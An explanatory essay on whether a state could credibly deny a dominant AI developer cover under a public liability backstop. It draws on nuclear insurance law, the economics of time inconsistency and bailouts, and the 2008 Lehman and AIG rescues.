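# Whether a state could credibly exclude a dominant AI developer from a public backstop

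## What a public backstop for AI losses is, and what exclusion would deny

A public backstop is a state's commitment to pay losses above what companies and private insurers can bear. Governments have set up backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and since 2024 several researchers have proposed one for artificial intelligence. It would cover harm caused by the systems of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such harm could occur if, for example, a system helped someone build a biological weapon or brought down critical infrastructure. In return, the state could require developers to take safety measures. Exclusion means denying a named developer the cover that others have because it did not meet those requirements. Exclusion is hardest when the developer is dominant, meaning that its sudden loss would seriously harm the economy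 or national security.

As of early October 2026, no country appears to have enacted such a backstop. In the United States it is still a recommendation to Congress, made most recently in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. China is building a national risk-reserve system backed by state-controlled insurers, but CSIS describes it as a way to keep businesses insured when they adopt AI, which differs from covering a catastrophe caused by a developer. One reason for the delay, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), is that no AI event has yet caused losses large enough to force governments and insurers into a joint solution.

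The argument for a backstop starts from the fact that lawsuits can't make a developer pay more than it owns. If a developer owns $20 billion and one of its models could cause $100 billion of damage, the last $80 billion gives it no extra reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Insurance can supply the missing money, but it creates moral hazard: a firm takes less care when someone else will bear the loss. Charity hazard is moral hazard that comes from expecting public help nobody promised. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts both judgment-proofness and charity hazard among the distortions that insurance might correct if the insurer monitors its customers and charges them according to risk. Cristian Trout, who is cited again below, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems and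 would gain from a larger market for it.

### The nuclear model

Most of the AI proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on liability for nuclear accidents. The first layer of cover under the Act is the operator's own insurance. The owner of a power plant buys $500 million of private liability cover for each site, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025).

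The industry pays for the second layer, and only after an accident. If damage exceeds $500 million, every operator owes a share of the excess, including operators whose reactors were not involved. The regulations in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, limit that share to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, and to $24.714 million in any one year. With 95 reactors in the pool, the per-accident limits add up to about $15 billion. If claims look likely to exceed both layers, a 5 percent surcharge brings the total for both layers above $16 billion.

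The state provides the third layer, but the Act commits it to less than summaries suggest. The statute, govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, caps the operators' liability at the sum of the first two layers. Above the cap, Congress undertakes to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public, which may include new spending or a levy on the operators. It has set no money aside. The Act also contains a true federal indemnity, meaning a contract to pay another party's legal liabilities, but it covers only licensees whose required insurance is below $560 million and pays at most $500 million. For a large power reactor, the formula leaves nothing. The top layer is therefore a political promise about how Congress will act after a disaster. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania did not test that promise, because insurers paid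 about $71 million, well within the first layer as it then stood.

How the scheme treats an operator that breaks the rules matters more for exclusion than the size of the layers. Under this scheme, the usual precedent for an AI backstop, the operator's licence and assets are at risk, but the public's compensation is unaffected. An operator must hold insurance as a condition of its licence, and the NRC may suspend or revoke the licence if the insurance is inadequate. If an operator fails to pay its share into the second layer, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien, a legal claim on all the operator's property, for the amount. An operator that is able to repay but has not done so after 120 days faces a 30-day suspension and can then lose its licence. Under the standard federal indemnity contract, eCFR's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*, the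 government's obligations survive both the operator's breach and its bankruptcy, except that an operator in breach can lose payment for damage to its own property. The statute also makes the second layer available to every large operator and compulsory for all of them.

Terrorism cover in the United States works differently, because the federal government shares losses with insurers and has no direct contract with the firms they insure. Insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay a deductible, the government pays most of the loss above a threshold, and the Treasury then recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on later premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit 2026). For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose only that insurers estimate losses from hypothetical disasters each year, as they already do for terrorism.

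Copying the nuclear layers for AI would raise two problems of scale. The private layer is small. CSIS reports that OpenAI has roughly $300 million of cover and that specialist AI policies stop at about $50 million per customer. The industry layer would also have very few members. Five developers of equal size would each have to owe $3 billion to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors supply at $158 million apiece. Expelling one developer would shrink the pool by a fifth, compared with about 1 percent for expelling one reactor from the nuclear pool.

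### What the AI proposals do about rule-breakers

The earliest proposal is also the most detailed about incentives. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, written before he joined AIUC, Trout (2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers directly, with no insurance company in between. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the risk, as estimated by experts in a regular survey. Respondents would be rewarded for answers that prove more common than they had collectively predicted, a rule meant to make honesty the best strategy. Developers would also take the survey, though a developer's own answer could be excluded when setting its fee. The fees would fund safety research.

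Trout needs the fee to put pressure on developers in advance, because some of the disasters he considers are so large that compensation afterwards would be meaningless. He concedes that human extinction would leave even governments judgment-proof. The proposal includes heavy fines for collusion in the survey, and it would bar a developer that skipped the last survey from training a new frontier model until the next one. A riskier developer would pay a higher fee, but no rule would end its cover for unsafe conduct.

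Trout reserves that scheme for risks no private insurer could take. For catastrophes that are still insurable, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers liable regardless of fault, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. He argues that the cap keeps the risk insurable, because premiums would be prohibitive without it. One objection is that a cap invites carelessness. Trout replies that liability already ends, in practice, when a company runs out of money, so a legal cap set well above that point, combined with compulsory insurance, would improve on the current situation.

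*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) stays closer to the layered model. It proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, a shared industry pool, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the rarest and largest losses. In the working-paper version, the pool absorbs recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, unlike its nuclear counterpart. That version also describes oversight through "adaptive eligibility criteria". Because a developer can fail an eligibility test, this proposal's wording comes closest of all the proposals to exclusion, but the abstract leaves open what would happen to a developer that failed.

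CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop and hold it in reserve. A national database of AI incidents would come first, then a map of which losses businesses cannot insure, because Congress would otherwise lack the information it needs to set the terms. Federal money would pay only for losses beyond those covered by industry money, and the statute would define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. The recommendation includes no safety conditions for cover and no penalty for breaking them. A separate recommendation calls for state-licensed private auditors to check safety. Fathom, the non-profit that funded the paper, developed that idea.

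Yet one bill that CSIS discusses would take protection away from companies that break the rules. Under Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August 2026, a company whose AI system passed such an audit would gain a legal presumption that it is not liable for the kinds of harm the audit covered. It would lose the presumption on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, material misrepresentation to the auditor, or concealment of a serious risk discovered later. The bill involves no public money, but it makes a benefit conditional and states the grounds for withdrawing it, which the backstop proposals do not do.

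The fullest statement of what a state might ask for in return for a backstop comes from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Contributors include staff of insurers and brokers, as well as individual employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and not all of them endorse every claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the state already stands behind critical sectors, whether or not it admits this, so it does better to commit openly and ask for something in return. That could include security requirements, transparency rules and premiums. The report suggests that a mutual insurer, owned jointly by developers, could provide part of the private cover. It doesn't address what would happen to a developer that accepted the commitment and then ignored the security requirements, or give amounts for the layers of AI cover. CSIS says the report sketches roughly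 $500 million in private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but in the report's chapter on catastrophes those amounts describe the nuclear scheme, with a second layer of about $13 billion (lower than the NRC's current figure). The diagram for AI is marked as illustrative.

### What the state would be withholding

Exclusion could deny a developer payment of its liabilities, the insurance it needs to operate, or rescue from insolvency. These three forms of exclusion have very different effects and fall on different people.

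The first case is liabilities. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion causes a disaster costing $100 billion. Suppose that private insurance and the industry pool pay the first $15 billion and the state would normally pay the other $85 billion. If the state excludes the developer after the disaster, the developer owes the $85 billion itself. It pays $20 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims go without the remaining $65 billion. The state could instead pay the victims in full and then claim the $85 billion from the developer. The developer would still go bankrupt, but taxpayers would bear the missing $65 billion. The state can therefore compensate victims without protecting the firm. If it treats the two as a single decision, excluding the developer leaves most of the loss with people who did nothing wrong.

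A liability cap complicates exclusion. Under a close copy of Price-Anderson, the developer would owe nothing above the cap, so if the state refused to pay the top layer, the victims would bear all the losses in that layer. For exclusion to hurt the developer, the law would also have to lift the developer's cap.

Withdrawing the insurance a firm needs to operate is a sanction for use before any disaster. It depends on a rule that developers may not operate uninsured, which Trout and Stetler both want, so that losing cover amounts to losing the licence. CSIS gives an example of how strong this sanction can be. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require such insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply without a naval blockade. Without a rule against operating uninsured, an excluded developer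 would keep operating without cover, and the next victims would be worse off than if the state had done nothing.

The advantage of excluding a developer early is that no victims are yet waiting for money and the developer can still correct the fault and return. But exclusion would burden everyone who depends on the developer's systems, which for a dominant developer could include much of the economy. It also does not address harm that models already released may still cause. A nuclear operator that loses its licence must normally keep its insurance until all radioactive material has left the site. The AI equivalent of that material would be a model that customers still run, or one whose files are already public and that nobody can recall. Cover for these models would have to continue after the exclusion, or the people they harm would have no one to compensate them.

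A liability backstop pays the claims of outsiders, whereas a rescue uses public money or guarantees to keep a failing firm running, whether or not the firm was entitled to them. Price-Anderson does not pay to rebuild an operator's reactor, and operators must carry separate insurance of at least $1.06 billion per site for stabilising and cleaning up after an accident. An AI developer could also fail without an accident, for instance if investors lost confidence in AI, a danger that Trout and colleagues take seriously. Excluding the developer from the backstop would not stop a government from lending it money later. A dominant developer that expects such a loan has less to fear from losing its indemnity, and Trout's 2024 proposal rests on the premise that a government cannot credibly promise to refuse help to a critical sector.

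## Why a promise to exclude is hard to keep

Exclusion deters a developer only if the developer expects the state to go through with it. Trout's proposal assumes that governments "cannot credibly commit" to refusing help to the victims of a major disaster or to critical sectors. The reasoning is much older than the debate about AI. The threat of refusing help makes firms careful, but once a disaster has happened, the threat has failed and refusing help only adds to the damage. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because it is best to announce in advance but no longer best to carry out when the time comes.

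### How a good policy turns into a bad one

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, but once houses are standing, protecting them with dams and levees is better than letting them flood. The government could announce that it will never build the dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and the policy would cost nothing. But people can work out that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build on the flood plain and the government pays for the dams. A developer that cuts corners on safety while hospitals and banks come to depend on its systems is in a similar position to the house-builders.

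The government in this story is neither weak nor badly informed. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on what society wants and that policymakers know what their actions will do. The problem is one of timing. Let x be the care a developer takes before a disaster, π the policy the state adopts after it, and S(x, π) the welfare of society. After the disaster x is fixed, so the state chooses the policy at which

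∂S/∂π = 0.

A state that could bind itself beforehand would also take into account that x depends on the policy the developer expects. It would choose the policy at which

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0.

The extra term measures how much the expected policy changes the developer's care and how much that care is worth. Kydland and Prescott's version allows more decisions on each side but leads to the same result. The two policies are the same only if expectations have no effect on earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour makes no difference to welfare. Neither exception applies here, because exclusion is meant to change earlier behaviour that matters a great deal.

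Their other example, patents, suggests that states can keep some promises of this kind. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so a government that decided each case afresh would never honour a patent. Yet governments grant patents for a fixed term and mostly leave them alone, because cancelling one would bring a modest gain and alarm every other inventor. The case for keeping the promise is much weaker with a dominant AI developer, because keeping it could cost the public an enormous amount and only a handful of other developers would be watching to see whether the state did.

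### Victims and the Samaritan's dilemma

People's suffering alone may also make it hard for a state to refuse help. The economist James Buchanan named this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (reprinted 2025). In the essay, a Samaritan gives money to someone who could work but does not. According to an account in ProMarket, an economics publication, she could change his behaviour by refusing, but she would first have to watch him go hungry. Buchanan thought that people had become too "soft" to accept a loss now for a better outcome later, and that they lacked what he called strategic courage.

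*Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to Buchanan's model and finds that it creates the dilemma only if the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who does nothing in return. A Samaritan who is happy to give regardless has no dilemma, though the recipient still has no reason to work.

In Buchanan's story, the person who receives help is also the person whose behaviour a refusal would correct. The story fits an AI disaster badly in this respect, because the victims did nothing to cause it. The state has little to gain from refusing to help them, since it can pay them and still pursue the developer.

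The developer's customers are harder to separate from it. A hospital that depends on an excluded company's system has broken no rule, but the quickest way to help it may be to keep the company running. Trout's two claims, about victims and about critical sectors, begin to overlap in this case.

Trout's claim about critical sectors doesn't rule out excluding a single firm. A government that would never let its whole banking system collapse might be willing to close one bank. Trout also assumes the claim without testing it. Whether it extends to a single AI developer depends largely on whether other developers could take over that developer's work.

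### When several firms fail together

In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) model two banks that each choose which of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the other can buy it, and the regulator doesn't need to spend public money on a rescue. If both fail, the regulator must either rescue them or sell them to outsiders who would run them less well. It rescues both whenever that costs less than selling them.

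If two banks expect a generous enough rescue when both fail, they lend to the same industry so that they will fail together. The regulator could prevent this by promising to close both banks, but nobody would believe the promise, because closing them would be the wrong decision once both had failed.

The historical record is broadly consistent with the model. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a survey of 104 bank failures in 24 countries during the 1980s and early 1990s, in which governments rescued 73 of the banks and liquidated 31. Rescues were common, but the survey doesn't show how many of those governments had promised to refuse them, or how many of the banks had broken rules. Another study they cite, covering 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002, is more relevant. When a bank failed alone, the authorities usually looked for a private solution that left the losses with shareholders, managers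 and sometimes creditors. In system-wide crises, they provided guarantees and emergency loans, and very rarely liquidated banks.

The model gives different results for banks of unequal size. A large bank can buy a small one but not the reverse, so the regulator may have to rescue the large bank even if it fails alone. The small bank then gains from taking the same risks as the large one, because it is more likely to be rescued if both fail. The large bank prefers to take different risks, so that it can buy the small bank cheaply if that bank fails. If the same logic held for AI, a dominant developer could expect help whether or not its competitors also failed, while a smaller one could gain some protection by sharing the dominant developer's weaknesses.

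Acharya and Yorulmazer consider their explanation more specific to banking than other explanations of why firms copy one another. AI developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use the same chips, cloud providers and training methods, so these similarities would be poor evidence that they expect a rescue.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, argue that governments often can't choose whom they help. A central bank that cuts interest rates to save struggling banks cuts them for the whole economy. Much of the harm this does is roughly the same whether few banks or many need help, so the authorities hold back when few banks are in trouble but have "little choice but intervening" when most are. A bank that stays cautious while its competitors take risks therefore gives up profit and gets little in return.

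Untargeted support would also weaken exclusion. If investors lost confidence in AI and a government responded with cheap loans for every data centre in the country, a developer that had lost its cover under the backstop would still benefit.

### A worked example

A simple example with invented figures shows how these pressures affect a developer's decision. Suppose that a developer has broken the safety rules and its system has caused a disaster. The state can exclude the developer and let it fail, or it can rescue it. Let F be the cost to the public if the developer fails, and B the cost of rescuing it. A rescue would also break the state's word, and R is the value the state places on keeping it. The state rescues the developer if

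F > B + R.

If F = 300, B = 100 and R = 50, letting the developer fail costs 300 (F) and rescuing it costs 150 (B + R), so the state rescues it.

The developer had decided earlier whether to follow the rules. Breaking them saved it 10 and created a 3 percent chance of disaster. If a disaster happens, the developer loses 1,000 if the state excludes it and nothing if the state rescues it. If q is the probability that the state enforces exclusion, the developer's expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 × q, or 30q. It complies only if 30q is at least 10, so q must be at least one third. Exclusion therefore doesn't have to be certain to deter the developer. But if everyone knows that F will be 300, q is zero and the developer breaks the rules.

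Nobody knows F in advance, because it depends on what fails and who is using it. Suppose instead that F is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 300. The state enforces exclusion when F is 150 or less, which is half the range, so q is 0.5. The developer's expected loss is 15, more than the 10 it would save by not complying, so it complies.

Now suppose the developer grows, more of the economy comes to depend on it, and the range of F becomes 0 to 600. The state still enforces exclusion only when F is 150 or less, which is now a quarter of the range. With q at 0.25, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and the developer breaks the rules, even though the law and the value the state places on keeping its word have not changed.

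If M is the top of the range, q equals (B + R)/M, as long as M is larger than B + R. For q to reach one third, M can be at most 3(B + R), which is 450 here. A developer whose failure could cost more than that would not take the threat seriously enough to comply.

The example assumes that a rescue costs the developer nothing, which needn't be true. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the regulator can take part of a rescued bank's shares. If rescue cost the large developer just over 111, about a ninth of what exclusion would cost it, the developer would comply even with q at 0.25. But they find a limit to this penalty, because owners left with too small a stake have little reason to run the bank well. They also mention economist Charles Goodhart's argument that managers respond to the threat of dismissal, not closure. They reply that a bank may be unable to do without its managers' expertise.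 An AI developer might well depend on its senior researchers in the same way.

### Three levers

The state can make exclusion more credible by lowering F, raising R, or taking the decision away from the people who face the crisis.

Lowering F means making the developer's failure less harmful, for example by ensuring that hospitals and government departments can switch quickly to another company's system. In the example, reducing the top of the range from 600 to 450 is just enough to restore compliance. This is the only one of the three levers that also reduces the damage if the state does carry out its threat. But the state has to act early, because it can't create alternatives in the middle of a crisis. The same solution works in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, where a law against building means the government never has houses to protect.

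Farhi and Tirole argue that if regulation is costly, the authorities should concentrate on the institutions they would be most tempted to rescue. In their model, the best regulation limits how much short-term debt a bank can take on, and breaking banks into smaller ones achieves nothing because the smaller banks would still take the same risks at the same time. Splitting a dominant AI developer might achieve little for the same reason. If both halves kept running copies of one model, a flaw in that model would still stop them both, and F would hardly change.

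Raising R means giving the state more to lose from breaking its word. Farhi and Tirole describe a 2010 model by the economists V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe in which the best outcome depends on everyone expecting the government to refuse rescues. A single rescue there shifts expectations to the worst outcome, so every rescue brings a large fixed loss on top of the money spent. In the worked example, the state would have to value its word at 100 instead of 50 to deter the larger developer.

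A reputation for excluding firms as promised is valuable only if the state expects to use it again. A bank regulator deals with many banks over many years, while an AI backstop might have five members. The official who decides may also have left office before the damage to the state's reputation becomes visible. Acharya and Yorulmazer suggest that short horizons can lead regulators to rescue banks even when a rescue is the wrong decision at the time. They cite research that linked delays in announcing bank failures to elections in 21 large emerging economies.

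The remaining option is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalises or prevents breaking a promise. Dughera and Marciano (2025) report in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* that Buchanan favoured something similar for his Samaritan, recommending institutions that would keep personal involvement out of welfare programmes. For AI, a legislature could give the decision to an independent agency, or pass a law that automatically ends a developer's cover when an auditor finds a serious violation.

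Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough for the public to notice when a government departs from them. They also suggest that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years, so that it could not rewrite them to suit the moment. But they would make the rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations", and the collapse of a dominant AI developer would be such an emergency. A legislature can also usually repeal its own laws. If overriding the law would take an extra 50 in time and political effort, the law has the same effect in the example as raising R by 50. That may be enough to deter a rescue, but the government could still choose one.

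A rule that nobody could override would remove this doubt, but if F turned out to be 600, the state would have to accept a loss of 600 rather than pay 100 for a rescue. Deterrence doesn't require such a rigid rule. The larger developer complies once q reaches one third, so a rule that barred a rescue when F was 200 or less and allowed one above that would be sufficient. Such a limit would be hard to write into law, since officials under pressure would have a strong reason to say that the damage was above it.

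Trout's risk-based fee would not depend on the promise. In the example, a fee that rose by 10 or more when a developer broke the rules would make it comply even if q were zero. But the state would have to detect the violation before any disaster, and governments have a poor record of setting risk-based fees. Trout notes that the US flood insurance programme has struggled to charge for risk, and that the terrorism and nuclear programmes charge essentially flat rates. He still counts the last two as a partial success because they led firms to buy more private insurance.

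### Keeping developers guessing

A state could also refuse to say what it would do, which central bankers call constructive ambiguity. If the state announced that it would always rescue dominant developers, q would be zero. If it announced that it never would, few people would believe it, and breaking the promise could damage its credibility in other areas. Silence might keep developers worried enough to comply, since q only has to reach one third. It would also leave the state free to rescue only those developers whose failure would be ruinous.

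A state can hide its intentions more easily than its incentives. A developer knows which banks, hospitals and military units use its systems, so it may be able to estimate F better than the government can. Kydland and Prescott point out that time inconsistency can cause harm even when people can't predict policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how the government will react.

Ambiguity is also least effective against the firms that matter most. In a 1999 model by the economist Xavier Freixas, summarised by Acharya and Yorulmazer, the cost of liquidating a bank rises with its size, and above a certain size rescue is always the regulator's best choice. A medium-sized developer might be unsure whether it is above that size, but a dominant one would have little doubt.

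Silence also makes a refusal less likely, as the worked example shows. A state that has promised nothing breaks no promise when it rescues a developer. If R therefore falls from 50 to zero, the state refuses a rescue only when F is 100 or less. q then drops from 0.5 to one third for the smaller developer, which is only just enough, and from 0.25 to one sixth for the larger one. The ambiguity would also make private cover harder to price, because insurers need to know where their losses end and the state's begin.

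Public anger might do more than silence to make a refusal believable. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the reputation of the whole industry. Politicians who then spent public money on the developer responsible could lose votes, which would raise B, the cost of a rescue. If anger added 50 to B, the larger developer in the example would barely comply, provided it had foreseen the anger when deciding whether to follow the rules. But F would probably also be highest in the worst disasters, and voters furious with the company might still want its services restored. A government could try to satisfy both demands by dismissing the managers, wiping out the shareholders and keeping the company running with public money.

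## The 2008 rescues: Lehman Brothers refused, AIG and the major banks saved

In September 2008 the United States government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. That same day, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told reporters that the talks about American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, had nothing to do with a government loan. The next day the government approved a loan to keep AIG from failing. In return, it took almost 80 percent of the company's shares and dismissed its chief executive.

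None of the firms that needed help in 2008 belonged to a scheme with safety conditions, so the government could not exclude any of them for breaking the rules. It had to decide whether to rescue firms that had no right to a rescue. Refusal posed the same difficulty as exclusion, because it could make other firms more careful only if the government let the refused firm fail.

### From Bear Stearns to Lehman Brothers

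The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally lends to banks. In 2008, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act also allowed it to lend to other companies in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The borrower had to show that it couldn't get enough credit elsewhere, and its security had to satisfy the regional Reserve Bank that made the loan.

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve used this power to support JPMorgan Chase's purchase of the investment bank Bear Stearns with $28.2 billion in federal loans. Private parties still bore much of the risk, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to oversee the crisis spending. The report contrasts this with the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, when the Federal Reserve pressed private firms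 to step in and no public money was used.

In early September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that Congress had chartered to support mortgage lending. Paulson said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Dana Perino and Secretary of the Treasury Henry Paulson* (2008) that the government was "living up to our responsibilities", which he traced to congressional charters going back decades.

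Lehman had no such charter. On Friday 12 September, people familiar with Paulson's thinking told reporters that he adamantly opposed using government money to resolve Lehman's problems. A broadcast carried by Connecticut Public (2008) reported that potential buyers seemed to want the kind of support JPMorgan had received in March. One argument the broadcast gave for refusing was that firms overexposed to Lehman had had plenty of time to reduce their exposure.

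Officials spent the weekend in New York with the heads of large financial firms, looking for a private solution. They didn't find one, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. In CF Public's *Paulson Tries to Calm Nerves on Wall Street* (2008), the economist Alan Blinder compared the talks to a game of chicken in which neither side gave way, and suggested that each was probably surprised the other hadn't. If he was right, the Bear Stearns rescue had made the government's refusal hard to believe, and Wall Street had less reason to pay for Lehman's rescue while it thought the government would eventually do so.

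Paulson met reporters at the White House that afternoon. Asked why he had supported help for Bear Stearns but not for Lehman, he said the circumstances were very different and that he had "never once considered" public money appropriate for Lehman. He said he did not take moral hazard lightly. But when a reporter asked whether he meant there would be no more rescues, he answered, "Don't read it as no more."

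He was firmer about AIG. Asked whether the Federal Reserve was giving the company a bridge loan, he said that what was happening in New York was a private-sector effort and had "nothing to do with any bridge loan from the government". Bankers from JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were trying to arrange private financing at the time. But in a later lawsuit by AIG's shareholders, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler (2015) found that officials were already unwilling to let AIG go bankrupt, and that the Federal Reserve's governors approved the loan the next day.

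### How AIG came to need a rescue

At its peak AIG had more than $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers, and its ordinary insurance businesses were still profitable in 2008. Its trouble came from two other activities.

One was the sale of credit default swaps by a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products. A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the debt is not repaid. Many of AIG's swaps covered collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that pay out from a pool of other debts. These pools often included home loans to borrowers with poor credit. Financial Products stopped selling swaps on the riskiest kinds of pool in 2005, but it kept the contracts it had already sold and had not protected itself against losses on them. In June 2007 it had $465 billion of swaps on supposedly very safe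 debt.

AIG could run out of cash on these contracts long before any borrower defaulted. The contracts required it to give customers cash as collateral if the market value of the insured debt fell or a rating agency downgraded the debt or AIG itself. Suppose a bank had bought protection on $1 billion of mortgage securities and their market price fell to $800 million. AIG might then have to hand over up to $200 million, depending on the contract, even if every payment on the securities had arrived on time. Handing over more cash further weakened AIG's credit rating, and a downgrade would entitle customers to demand still more.

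Goldman Sachs made one of the early demands, for almost $2 billion, in July 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). By the summer of 2008 the demands totalled tens of billions of dollars.

AIG's other problem was its securities lending. Its life insurers lent out bonds, received cash as collateral and invested most of that cash in mortgage securities. Borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash back within days, but the investments had an average maturity of about five years. A state regulator told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that AIG had kept only about 20 percent of the collateral in cash.

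No regulator had a complete view of these risks. State regulators supervised the insurance subsidiaries, but federal deregulation prevented them from regulating the swaps, which resembled insurance (Insurance Journal, 2011, reporting the findings of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission). The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, was responsible for the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank, which had only $1.1 billion in assets (Office of Thrift Supervision testimony, 2010). The agency noted that Financial Products had been operating long before the agency took over AIG's supervision in 2000. The commission concluded that AIG had picked a weak regulator.

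The regulators also shared little of what they knew. GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011) found that when they met to discuss AIG in November 2007, the state regulators knew about losses in securities lending and the Office of Thrift Supervision was worried about the swaps. According to the lead state regulator, the Office did not tell the states about its concern. GAO found no sign that any of them told the Federal Reserve about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008.

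On 29 July, AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whether the company could borrow from it if needed. Geithner told him this was unlikely, for reasons of moral hazard, because AIG was an insurance company and not a bank. No official came closer to telling AIG that it was outside the safety net. Seven weeks later, the New York Fed gave AIG the largest loan ever made under section 13(3).

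By mid-August the New York Fed's staff had concluded that AIG needed to act aggressively. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes a list of the company's weaknesses from that month, including contracts that would trigger large demands for cash if AIG were downgraded. On Friday 12 September AIG told the New York Fed that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. The estimate rose to $45 billion on Sunday and at least $75 billion on Monday, when rating agencies downgraded the company. The downgrades alone added about $20 billion to its needs. To protect policyholders, insurance regulators sensibly stopped AIG's subsidiaries from lending to the parent company, but this cut off another source of cash.

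### The loan of 16 September

The New York Fed asked JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to organise a private loan for AIG. They worked through Monday night but failed, mainly because AIG appeared to need tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth. The Oversight Panel criticises the choice of these two banks because both stood to gain heavily from a public rescue.

On Tuesday afternoon Geithner called Willumstad to say that an offer was coming and that the board had about two hours to accept it. He added that Willumstad would not like the terms and would not be running the company. AIG could borrow up to $85 billion for two years at about 12 percent interest, plus fees. The government would receive 79.9 percent of the company, a stake small enough to keep AIG's assets and debts off the Federal Reserve's accounts. Its formal price was $500,000 plus the promise to lend. One of the twelve directors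 voted against the offer, and the others judged it better than bankruptcy.

The government later defended the loan in court by arguing that AIG's failure would have had worse consequences than Lehman's did. Geithner had pointed to AIG's greater size, its more complex derivatives and its closer links to European and Asian banks. Paulson testified that the financial system could withstand Lehman's failure but not AIG's. A government chart from 16 September showed 19 banks with significant exposure to AIG, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and UBS.

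In the terms of the earlier worked example, officials thought F, the cost of letting AIG fail, was far greater than the cost of rescuing it. The Oversight Panel argues that they had more than these two choices. The government could, in its view, have sought a private rescue sooner, combined public and private money, or lent only on condition that AIG's business partners accepted less than they were owed. The panel concedes that a private rescue might have been impossible and that the options had narrowed sharply by the final hours. Much of the problem was that officials had concentrated on saving Lehman and left AIG to find its own money, so when they changed course, they had little time to make AIG's failure less damaging.

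### What the refusal cost

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission dates the start of the worst market disruption in postwar American history to Lehman's bankruptcy. The Dow Jones index fell 504 points on 15 September. That afternoon a reporter told Paulson that banks were charging each other two or three times the Federal Reserve's target rate for overnight loans, even though the Fed had supplied $70 billion that morning. Investors pulled out of money market funds, which then sold the short-term debt that companies use to pay everyday bills.

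Lehman's failure was one of several causes of the crisis. House prices had been falling since 2006, and AIG had reported its urgent need for cash three days before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. But Lehman's failure made AIG's position much worse, because AIG's trading partners began to withhold payments and refused even short-term secured deals. Investors also took the failure as a sign that other large firms might not have access to federal help. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, later testified that 12 of the 13 most important U.S. financial institutions had failed or been at risk of failing.

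In 2008, refusing one firm made refusing the next more damaging, whereas the worked example treated each developer's F as independent of what the state did to others. A refusal should normally make later threats more believable, because other firms see it and take more care, but this works only if they have time to change their behaviour. AIG had sold its swaps years before and couldn't make itself safer between Monday and Tuesday, while its lenders could withdraw immediately.

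Something similar could happen if several AI developers relied on the same investors or cloud companies. Excluding one could cause investors to abandon the others, and the state might then have to rescue a developer it would otherwise have let fail. That risk would be smaller if the state acted while the industry was healthy.

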